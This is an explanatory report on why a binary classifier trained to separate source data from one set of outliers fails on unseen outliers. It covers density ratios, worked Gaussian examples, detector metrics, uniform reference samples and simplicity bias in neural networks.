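# Why a binary classifier trained to separate two datasets fails to detect a third unseen distribution

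## Unfamiliar inputs and how detectors of them are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Most models have no way to reject an input, so they produce an output even when the input is unfamiliar. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) gives two examples. A phone assistant for English speakers turns speech in another language into an English sentence that usually bears no resemblance to what the speaker said, and a text reader trained only on pictures of text outputs words for parts of an image that contain none. A classifier trained to tell familiar inputs from a collected set of unfamiliar ones can separate those two sets almost perfectly and still do poorly at detecting inputs from a third.

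### Why a model gives confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier computes one number for each class it can name, the class's logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Here f_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The probabilities sum to one for any input, so a classifier of cats and dogs splits 100% between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an aeroplane. This design assumes that the classes in the training data are all the classes there are. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls this the closed set assumption.

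An even split on the aeroplane would be a usable warning, but it is uncommon, partly because the exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With two classes, logits of 3 and −1 already give the first class 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. The other reason is that the network is trained only to tell the two classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier needs only the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and that an aeroplane may happen to have one of those features in a strong form. Training does not require the network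 to measure how little the aeroplane looks like either animal.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that overconfidence gets worse with distance in ReLU networks, a very common family whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof starts from the known fact that such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and that within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The logits then grow in proportion to the multiplier, and so do the gaps between them, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, which is a very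 mild condition. Doubling the logits in the two-class example to 6 and −2 raises the confidence from 98% to 99.97%, and further scaling brings it arbitrarily close to 100%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of tempering overconfident networks, means that the input must be scaled further to reach the same confidence, but the confidence still approaches 100%.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images, but a network can still be confident on unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kind, 80% on pictures of house numbers and about 83% on noise. Later, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that a specially constructed extra class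 comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. An unfamiliar photograph may not be far enough from the training data for that guarantee to apply.

Confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tends to be lower on them than on correctly classified familiar inputs, and a simple threshold on confidence became the baseline for later detectors.

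### What test error covers

A developer normally judges a classifier by its error on test data that played no part in training. The justification is an approximation. Let h be the classifier, ℓ a loss function that charges for wrong answers, and (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m) a test set of m labelled examples from a distribution D. Then

expected loss of h on D ≈ (1/m) × [ℓ(h(x_1), y_1) + … + ℓ(h(x_m), y_m)]

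The developer wants to know the left side, the average loss on future inputs, and can compute the right side. The two agree for large m if the test examples and the future inputs all come independently from the same D. Statisticians call this the assumption of independent and identically distributed (IID) data. Under that assumption, if a classifier has a 1% error rate on 10,000 test images, its true error rate is probably within about 0.2 percentage points of 1%.

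Suppose that some future inputs come from a different distribution. The sum on the right contains no term from that distribution, so by itself it gives no information about the loss there. Shafaei and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, the outputs on such inputs can be arbitrarily bad. Lowering the test error doesn't help, because that error is measured on the original distribution. They conclude that a reliable system should first check whether an input comes from the expected distribution and only then use the prediction. The prediction for an input that passes can still be wrong, but the ordinary error rate applies.

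### Terms and image sets

The *source distribution* D_s is the distribution of inputs that a system is built to handle. Inputs from D_s are also called in-distribution, and any other input is an *out-of-distribution input*, or *outlier*. A *reject function* r accepts an input x as a source input when r(x) = 0 and rejects it as an outlier when r(x) = 1. Most detectors compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. From here on, a higher score means "more in-distribution", although some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, use the opposite direction.

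Shafaei and colleagues took the reject function r from the theory of abstention, in which a classifier may decline to answer for a penalty. In that theory, r should reject inputs that h would probably get wrong. Shafaei and colleagues instead use it to reject inputs from outside D_s, regardless of how h would classify them. If h classifies digits, for example, r should accept a badly smudged 4 that looks like a 9, because it still comes from D_s.

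The rest of this report distinguishes two kinds of outlier. *Training outliers*, D_v, are those a developer uses to fit or tune the detector, even if only to choose a single threshold. *Unseen outliers*, D_t, come from a third distribution that the developer does not use for fitting or tuning.

Outliers also differ in how hard they are to detect. *Near* outliers closely resemble the source data, and *far* outliers clearly do not. For a system trained on ordinary trucks, a photograph of a pickup truck is a near outlier and a handwritten digit is a far one. It is not always obvious where D_s ends. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog of a breed missing from the training set as an outlier, but the owner of a dog classifier would probably prefer the answer "dog" to a rejection. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about images from a new hospital, which many users want a model to handle rather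 than flag.

Most of the experiments use a few public image sets. The table lists their contents. The details of CIFAR-10 come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, and those of the house numbers come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*.

| Image set | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs in 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels |
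| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 colour photographs in 100 other, often similar classes, 32 × 32 pixels |
| SVHN | More than 600,000 colour images of house numbers from Google Street View, 32 × 32 pixels |
| TinyImagenet | About 110,000 photographs in 200 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, 64 × 64 pixels |
| OpenImages | About nine million varied photographs with labels for thousands of kinds of object, at full size |
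| 80 Million Tiny Images | About 80 million images from web searches for some 75,000 nouns, 32 × 32 pixels |

Both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so anyone who uses that collection as a source of outliers for CIFAR-10 has to remove the CIFAR images first, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Its creators withdrew the collection in 2020 because it contained derogatory category names and offensive images (The Next Web, 2020). Newer experiments, including those in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), often use a cleaned subset of 300,000 images instead.

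### The "none of the above" class

If the problem is that a classifier must choose among its existing classes, the natural fix is to add another. A cat-dog classifier, for example, would get a third class for anything else, trained on a collection of other pictures. Shafaei and colleagues call this solution trivial and raise three difficulties with it.

Someone has to define the "none" class. For a speech system built for English, it could mean all other languages or all other conceivable sounds. A cough, a passing lorry and a sentence in Finnish all break the assumption that the input is English, and the system is unprotected against any of them that the definition leaves out.

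Then the developer has to represent the class with a finite sample. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Even if every pixel could be only black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images of the same size, or about 10^236. Nearly all of those are noise that no camera would produce, so the number overstates the practical problem, but the set of remaining images is still open-ended. Developers sometimes search for inputs that a particular model gets wrong and add them to the class, a practice called hard-negative mining. Shafaei and colleagues regard this as an attempt to collect a finite sample that represents the class for one specific model.

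They consider model capacity the most prohibitive difficulty. A network that tells cats from dogs needs only a boundary between the two groups of pictures, wherever that boundary runs in the rest of the space. Separating cats and dogs from everything else requires a boundary that encloses them on every side, which takes a much more complex model. The complexity needed grows with the number of input values, which is 784 for an MNIST image, 3,072 for CIFAR and 12,288 for TinyImagenet. They allow that a "none" class might give reasonable results on low-dimensional problems such as reading printed characters.

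A simpler version leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a separate binary classifier as the reject function, with label 0 for samples of D_s and label 1 for samples of D_v. Its input can be the raw input or features computed by the original network. The same three difficulties apply, because D_v has to represent everything outside D_s. The detector is also a learned model, so its test error depends on the same IID assumption whose violations it is meant to detect.

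Researchers largely agree on when to train on example outliers. Valdenegro-Toro advises it only where the developer knows the outliers well and expects them. Li and colleagues call an "anything else" class the most natural way to correct a classifier that can name only familiar classes, but they add that its examples must share some structure and represent the outliers that will turn up. They say this is often unrealistic for a self-driving car, because the surprises are different each time. Training with stand-in outliers is still standard. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists the usual sources: noise, corrupted inputs, mixtures of classes and images from unrelated datasets.

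### Three ways of scoring a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that accuracy is a poor measure here because outliers may be rare. With 9,900 source inputs and 100 outliers, a detector that accepts every input is 99% accurate but detects none of the outliers.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of source inputs that a detector accepts and the share of outliers that it rejects. A detector that accepts everything gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. One that accepts 90% of source inputs and rejects 70% of outliers gets 80%. Shafaei and colleagues get the same measure by trimming the two groups to equal size and taking the share of correct decisions.

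*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of source inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a random source input scores higher than a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. For example, if three source images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3, the source image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier could still reach 90% against noise, even though its average confidence on noise was 91%, since real digits mostly received even higher confidence.

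Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can overstate how well a detector will work in use. If every source image scores above 0.9 and every unseen outlier scores 0.7, the AUROC is 100%. But if the developer set the threshold at 0.5 because the training outliers all scored below that, the detector accepts every unseen outlier and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

*FPR95* is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, with the threshold set using the source data alone. With 1,000 source images, one sets the threshold so that 950 of them pass. If 150 of 500 outliers also pass, FPR95 is 150/500, or 30%. Lower is better. FPR95 often makes a detector look worse than AUROC does. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their CIFAR-10 network to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC was 85% but the FPR95 was 78%, meaning that 78% of the house numbers passed as familiar.

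This definition, like *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), treats source inputs as the positive class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of source inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention, but the two versions of FPR95 measure different things, so their values cannot be compared between papers that use different conventions.

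## What the binary classifier learns: a ratio of two densities

A binary classifier used as a detector estimates the probability q(x) that an input x comes from the source distribution D_s rather than from the training outliers D_v. Developers usually fit it by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −log q(x) for a source input and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier. The best possible classifier under this loss has a simple formula, so one can calculate how it would treat a third distribution without training a model.

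### From the loss to the ratio

Let p_s(x) and p_v(x) be the densities of D_s and D_v, that is, how thickly each distribution spreads its probability around x. Let p(in) and p(out) be the shares of source inputs and outliers in the training data. The point x then adds this much to the expected loss:

−p_s(x) p(in) log q(x) − p_v(x) p(out) log(1 − q(x))

The best possible classifier can choose q(x) separately for every x, so it is enough to minimise this expression at a single point. Its derivative with respect to q(x) is

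−p_s(x) p(in) / q(x) + p_v(x) p(out) / (1 − q(x))

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for q(x) gives the optimal output, p(in|x):

p(in|x) = p_s(x) p(in) / [p_s(x) p(in) + p_v(x) p(out)]

For example, if the two training sets are equally large and p_s(x) is three times p_v(x), the optimal output is 75%. Dividing the output by one minus itself turns it into odds:

p(in|x) / (1 − p(in|x)) = [p_s(x) / p_v(x)] × [p(in) / p(out)]

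The last factor is the same for every input, so the classifier's ranking of inputs depends only on the *density ratio* p_s(x)/p_v(x). Estimating this ratio with a classifier is often called the density ratio trick, according to *Beyond the training set* (2023), which applies it to protein design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, use it on images because training one binary classifier takes much less compute than training two models of image density.

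*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) points out that this output is the optimal score if the outliers in deployment follow D_v. No other score then has a higher AUROC. But the formula does not include the density of the unseen outliers D_t, so an unseen outlier's score depends only on the values of p_s and p_v at that point.

Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. The classifier's output there does not affect the loss, so training does not constrain it. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, set the ratio to zero at such points, which makes them anomalies, but a trained network does not follow that convention. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend choosing training outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. Zhang and colleagues try to widen coverage by adding random noise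 to the outlier images. They add the same noise to the source images, because otherwise the classifier could separate the two sets by noise level alone.

The formula can also mislead where it is well defined. If p_s(x) is tiny but p_v(x) is far smaller, the ratio is large, and the classifier confidently accepts an input that the source distribution almost never produces. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou et al., 2025) gives a medical example in which the source data are blood pressure readings from healthy people and the known anomalies are readings from patients with high blood pressure. If a new patient has dangerously low pressure, the classifier marks the patient as healthy, because few healthy people have such a reading but even fewer of the high-pressure patients do.

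### A worked example

The same thing happens in an example simple enough to calculate exactly. Let D_s be N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the training outliers D_v follow N(4, 1) and the unseen outliers D_t follow N(−4, 1), so that the two outlier sets lie equally far from the source on opposite sides. The training data contain equal numbers from D_s and D_v. The logarithm of the density ratio is

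log [p_s(x) / p_v(x)] = −x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = 8 − 4x

This is zero at x = 2, so the best possible classifier accepts everything below 2 and rejects everything above it. The boundary lies two standard deviations from the centre of each training distribution. The classifier therefore accepts 97.7% of source inputs and rejects 97.7% of training outliers, for a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Its AUROC is about 99.8%.

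Practically all of D_t also lies below 2, so the classifier rejects only about one unseen outlier in a billion, and its balanced accuracy falls to (97.7% + 0%) / 2, or about 48.9%. The AUROC falls to about 0.2%, far below the chance level of 50%, because the log ratio keeps rising as x decreases, and almost every unseen outlier therefore looks more in-distribution than almost every source input. The log ratio is 8 at the centre of the source distribution, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the input is a source input. At the centre of D_t it is 24, or odds of about 26 billion to 1. The ratio is so large there because the source density at −4, though only about 0.00013, is still far higher than the density of D_v, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

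Moving the threshold does not help. A threshold at x = 1.64 accepts 95% of source inputs and only 0.9% of training outliers, but it also accepts essentially all unseen outliers. Changing the mix of training data does not help either. With nine source inputs for every outlier, the boundary moves to about x = 2.55, which is further from D_t.

A much cruder rule, rejecting x if |x| exceeds 2, accepts 95.4% of source inputs and rejects 97.7% of each outlier set.

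| Detector | Outliers in the test | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, boundary at x = 2 | D_v = N(4, 1) | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Density ratio, boundary at x = 2 | D_t = N(−4, 1) | 48.9% | 0.2% |
| Distance from 0, boundary at 2 | D_v = N(4, 1) | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Distance from 0, boundary at 2 | D_t = N(−4, 1) | 96.6% | 99.5% |

A developer who compared the two detectors only on D_s and D_v would choose the density ratio, because it is 1.1 percentage points better there. The distance rule does worse because it also rejects source inputs below −2, and the training outliers provide no evidence that this is worth doing.

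An AUROC near zero requires D_t to lie on the opposite side of the source from the training outliers. With more dimensions, unseen outliers can instead differ from the source in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Suppose each input has two coordinates, both with standard deviation 1. The source is centred at (0, 0) and the training outliers at (4, 0). The second coordinate has the same distribution in both sets, so it cancels out of the ratio. The log ratio is still 8 − 4x, where x is now the first coordinate.

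Suppose instead that the unseen outliers are centred at (0, 6). They lie further from the source than the training outliers do, and are easy to tell apart from it on a plot. But their first coordinate has the same distribution as the source's, so the classifier gives both the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC and balanced accuracy are both exactly 50%. A rule that rejects points more than 2.45 units from the source's centre would accept 95% of source inputs, while rejecting about 96% of the training outliers and nearly all of the unseen ones.

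Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of a separate outlier class. The network could detect bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

### Why more data does not help

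The calculations above use the exact densities, as if the developer had infinitely many samples from D_s and D_v and a perfect training procedure, so they contain no sampling error. The fitted boundary might fall at 1.9 or 2.1 with 100 samples from each set, and would be very close to 2.0 with a million, but the classifier accepts nearly all of D_t in each case.

This fault differs from overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its finite training sample and does worse on fresh samples from the same distributions. More training data usually reduces overfitting. The classifier in the example does not overfit, since it does as well on fresh samples of D_s and D_v as any classifier can. The developer wanted it to separate D_s from everything else but trained it only to separate D_s from D_v.

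Real classifiers can have both problems, and they can also depart from the optimal ratio where training data are scarce. Among 50,000 source samples in the one-dimensional example, only one or two would lie below −4, and D_v would almost certainly contribute none. A logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log ratio, would extend that line into the region and accept D_t. A neural network's estimate might curve up or down there with almost no effect on its training loss. A particular network may do better or worse on a particular D_t than the optimal classifier the formula describes.

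### Comparing the source with a spread-out reference

The classifier in the example fails because p_v is very small around the unseen outliers. One remedy is to replace D_v with a reference distribution spread over the whole input space, so that the denominator of the ratio is never close to zero. Steinwart and colleagues worked out what a classifier learns when it is trained with such a reference distribution.

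Anomalies can be defined as inputs that fall where the source data are not concentrated. Making this precise requires a known reference distribution µ and a threshold ρ. If h(x) is the density of the source data relative to µ, an input is anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ, and the remaining inputs form a *density level set*. Finding this set directly is hard, partly because nobody knows how to measure from samples how close an estimate is to the true set.

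Their solution is to label the source data +1, draw artificial points from µ, label those −1, and train a classifier to separate the two. If a share s of the weight goes to the source data, the optimal classifier outputs

P(+1|x) = s h(x) / [s h(x) + 1 − s]

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If the developer sets s = 1/(1 + ρ), the right side equals ρ, and the classifier accepts exactly the level set. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible classification error if and only if the regions they accept approach the true level set. A developer can therefore judge which of two detectors recovers the set better by measuring their classification error on fresh source data and fresh points from µ. Steinwart and colleagues compared detectors this way on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, without any labelled attacks.

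In the one-dimensional example, if µ is uniform between −10 and 10 and there are as many reference points as source inputs, the classifier accepts values between −2.04 and 2.04. This is almost the same range as the crude rule that worked on both outlier sets.

In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to ReLU networks. They prove that with enough normal data and random artificial points, the region that a suitably sized network accepts converges to the level set. They stress that the artificial points only help the network find the edge of the normal data and are not meant to resemble real attacks. In *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, Menon and Williamson show that the choice of loss determines how much the classifier learns about the density. A loss that weights the two kinds of error according to ρ recovers a single level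 set, whereas the usual logistic loss recovers the whole density, which is a harder problem.

A developer who already has some real outliers can keep them and add uniform samples. Suppose half of the training outliers in the example come from N(4, 1) and half from the uniform distribution between −10 and 10. The outlier density is then at least 0.025 everywhere in that range, and the ratio at x = −4 drops from 26 billion to about 0.005. The classifier accepts values between −2.35 and 2.01. Balanced accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.3% on N(4, 1) and rises from 48.9% to 95.9% on N(−4, 1). Below −10 the uniform density is zero, so the classifier would start accepting inputs again.

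Lau and colleagues tested this combination on a public network traffic dataset, training on one type of attack and testing on others. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where the chance level is the share of attacks in the test data.

| Unseen attack | Chance | Known attacks only | With 0.1% random points | With 100% random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
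| Probing | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.649 |

The percentages give the number of random points relative to the real training data. Without random points, the classifier did worse than chance on both attacks, as the one-dimensional example suggests it would. Adding very few random points corrected most of this problem. Adding more can weaken what the classifier learns from the known attack, so Lau and colleagues advise against adding too many.

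The theory does not determine which µ to choose. Steinwart and colleagues emphasise that µ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly, and that their justification for artificial points holds only if the points come from µ. If the user wants to catch intruders, then µ and ρ are guesses about how intruders behave. If those guesses are wrong, the classifier can separate the data from µ almost perfectly and still be poor at separating normal traffic from intrusions, which Steinwart and colleagues call model error. Training against D_v is the same mistake, with a narrower guess about what anomalies look like.

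### Why uniform noise helps little with images

A natural spread-out reference for images is uniform noise, which gives every pixel an independent random value. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this choice amounts to ranking images by the source density alone. They call two scores *equivalent* if they give the same AUROC for every possible pair of source and outlier distributions. This is the case exactly when a strictly increasing function turns one score into the other, and FPR95 is then the same as well. With pixel values between 0 and 1, uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, so the optimal classifier against noise outputs

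p_s(x) / [p_s(x) + λ], where λ = p(out) / p(in)

For any value of λ, the output increases with p_s(x), so the classifier ranks all images in the same order as an exact model of the source density would.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10 against uniform noise, its AUROC was 100% on fresh noise but averaged 45.9% over seven other outlier sets. It reached 71% on house numbers and only 35% on photographs of faces. The task was too easy, and the training loss came close to zero within a few passes through the data. Uniform noise has a negligible chance of producing anything that resembles a photograph, so the classifier never has to tell one kind of photograph from another. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute its scores on the other sets to random fluctuation.

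In principle, more data would fix this, because the optimal classifier does distinguish between photographs. In practice, the amount needed is out of reach. The theorem of Lau and colleagues bounds the classifier's excess error, the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible error. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−α(q+1) / (d + α(q+2)))

Here n is the size of the smallest training set, d is the number of input values, α measures how smooth the optimal output is, and q measures how rarely inputs fall near the boundary. If α = q = 1, halving the bound takes about 180 times as much data with the 12 measurements that Steinwart and colleagues used for network traffic, and about 2^1,537 times as much with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The bound covers the worst case, and photographs have a lot of structure that a network can exploit, so the real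 requirement is smaller. Still, the calculation shows why a method that works on a dozen measurements may not work on images.

Even a perfect density model would not always detect outliers. If the source distribution has 3,072 independent coordinates, each following N(0, 1), its density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero, but nearly all of its samples lie about 55 units away. Outliers concentrated at the centre would get higher density than almost every source input, so the AUROC would be near 0%. Something similar happens with real density models. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC on images of house numbers was 7%, meaning that it nearly always gave the house numbers the higher density. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers still do not fully understand why.

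Li and colleagues add that density depends on the units of measurement. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we record x² instead, the first has nine times the density of the second, although the inputs have not changed. A ratio of two densities stays the same because the change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

Li and colleagues also show that a worse density model can be a better detector. In their example, the source is N(0, 1), the outliers follow N(2, 1), and the model is a normal distribution whose mean the developer can choose. The correct mean, 0, gives an AUROC of about 86%. Moving the mean towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to about 92%, because the model then ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio. They take this as evidence that density is the wrong quantity to use for detection.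 The objection is sound if the developer knows that outliers lie to the right of the source. But for outliers from N(−2, 1), the shifted model would have an AUROC of about 8%, while the correct density model would still reach 86%.

A reference closer to real photographs makes the task harder and the classifier more useful, but the results still depend on which reference is used. Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from enlarged crops of its own images, and another to separate it from 80 Million Tiny Images. They also mixed the original CIFAR-10 images into both references so that the denominator of the ratio would not be zero on those images. On house numbers, the two classifiers had almost the same AUROC, 98.0% and 98.2%. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs, the classifier trained with crops scored 37.0% and the one trained with Tiny Images scored 97.3%.

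### Other detectors that learn the same ratio

Several detectors that look quite different from a binary classifier also depend on the density ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the optimal score of each. In the table, g(x) is p(in|x), the output of the best binary classifier, and c(x) is the highest class probability that the best ordinary K-class classifier would assign to x.

| Detector | Optimal score |
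|---|---|
| "None of the above" class, scored by one minus its probability | g(x) |
| Energy score, fine-tuned on training outliers | Equivalent to g(x) |
| Ratio of two density models, one for each set | Equivalent to g(x) |
| "None of the above" class, scored by the highest probability among the other classes | g(x) × c(x) |
| Outlier exposure, scored by the highest class probability | g(x) × [c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K |

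The energy score combines all of a classifier's logits into one number, and fine-tuning widens the gap between its values for source inputs and outliers. Outlier exposure, in the form that Bitterwolf and colleagues analysed, trains an ordinary classifier to spread its probability evenly over all K classes on training outliers. The first three detectors in the table have the same blind spots as the binary classifier, at least in the limit of infinite data. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that real models may approach that limit extremely slowly and differ greatly before they reach it.

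The last two scores also use the classifier's confidence, c(x), which can help when g(x) is wrongly close to 1 for an unseen outlier. With ten classes and c(x) = 0.3, both scores are near 0.3, which is low enough to suggest that x is an outlier. If the classifier is overconfident and c(x) is 0.99, both scores are near 0.99 and the outlier goes undetected.

Confidence can fail to separate outliers from source inputs that are themselves ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as training outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best classifier gives each of the K countries a probability of 1/K for a picture of that side. Outlier exposure trains it to give the same answer for a poker chip, so the two kinds of picture get identical scores. A binary classifier would separate them easily.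 The product g(x) × c(x) also separates them, since g(x) is near zero for the chip and near one for the coin. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend that product as the safest choice when the developer does not know what outliers to expect.

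## Which features a neural network uses to tell two datasets apart

The density ratio often constrains an image classifier only loosely. Two photograph collections occupy tiny parts of the space of possible images and may hardly overlap, so many different rules can separate the training samples without error. These rules can disagree about an image that belongs to neither collection, where both densities are practically zero. The rule a network learns depends on its architecture and on gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

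### A toy case with colour and shape

Suppose the source data are pictures of red circles, the training outliers are blue squares, and the unseen outliers are red squares. The detector receives two numbers for each picture. Colour is +3 for red and −3 for blue, and shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The larger numbers for colour stand in for the fact that a network can work out colour from pixels more easily than shape. The detector computes

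log odds of "source" = w_c × colour + w_s × shape

and accepts a picture if the result is positive.

Both weights start at zero. Under the cross-entropy loss, each picture changes the weights in proportion to its two numbers times the detector's current error on it. A red circle therefore moves (w_c, w_s) in the direction (3, 1). A blue square has the opposite numbers and the opposite label, so it moves the weights in the same direction. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 3 to 1, with w_c = 3k and w_s = k for some number k that grows during training.

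| Picture | Log odds | Probability of "source" at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle (source) | 10k | 99.3% |
| Blue square (training outlier) | −10k | 0.7% |
| Red square (unseen outlier) | 8k | 98.2% |

At the start of training, the detector gives every picture a probability of 50%, so its error on each is 0.5. When k reaches 0.5, the error has fallen to 0.0067, and each picture moves the weights about 75 times less than at first. Training has nearly stopped, and the small changes that remain only increase k. At k = 1, the detector gives a red square a probability of 99.97%.

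Shape alone could have separated the training sets. If the developer had converted the pictures to grey, the detector would have learned shape and rejected the red squares. Even if shape had counted for as much as colour, with w_s three times as large as w_c, the log odds for a red square would have been zero, leaving the detector undecided. A picture belongs to the source only if both its colour and its shape are right, but no training picture has one right and the other wrong, so training never penalises the detector for accepting such a picture.

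The red squares score slightly lower than the red circles, so a very strict threshold would separate them, but only because every red picture is equally red. If redness varied evenly between 2 and 4, the same weights would give an AUROC of about 78%. The developer would also have no red squares to use when choosing a threshold.

### Simplicity bias

"Easy" is harder to define for a real network because the network computes its own features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure how simple each feature is for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simpler if a classifier using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. One dataset has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to separate the two classes perfectly. The first coordinate needs only one cut. Along each of the other 49, the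 classes alternate in five slabs, so separating them takes four cuts.

To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex ones changed neither the performance nor the logits. The results were the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. When they removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100%. They also proved that gradient descent gives nearly all the weight to the simple coordinate in a network with one hidden layer trained on a similar dataset.

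Their image experiment resembles the toy case. Each image in one class has a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other has a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs did not change any network's accuracy. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. If a developer used one of the four as a detector for zeros with cars, it would accept zeros with trucks, just as the toy detector accepts red squares.

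These are extreme cases, because Shah and colleagues designed the data so that one feature was far simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly synthetic data because features are easier to define in such data. They give a general definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of the bias depend on carefully controlled datasets.

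The experiment with digits and photographs may also be less clear-cut than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined it with a spectral analysis of the networks, treating the top ranks as the most important features, and found that networks generally do respond to the photograph. So a network may learn something about the photograph even if its final answer does not depend on it.

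Researchers also disagree about how much of the simplicity bias comes from gradient descent. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), work on untrained networks has shown that the architecture alone can explain the bias, and ReLU units seem to be critical. If this is right, a better optimiser may not be enough to remove it. The paper's method changes the bias by learning a different activation function for each dataset.

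### Fingerprints in image collections

Ordinary image collections also differ in ways that a network can easily pick up, some of which have nothing to do with what the images show. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier to name the collection each image came from. With 1,000 training images from each of 12 collections, it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy reflects subject matter, since a few collections favoured city streets and others single objects. But when they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still named the right one of five collections 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, for example, and another had many racing cars.

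Torralba and Efros also trained car and person detectors on one collection at a time, then tested them on that collection's cars and people with negative examples pooled from six collections. For three of the collections, performance fell by about 20%, which suggests that the detectors mistook some of the new negatives for the object. They call this problem negative set bias, because the examples of "not a car" in a collection are only its own sample of other things.

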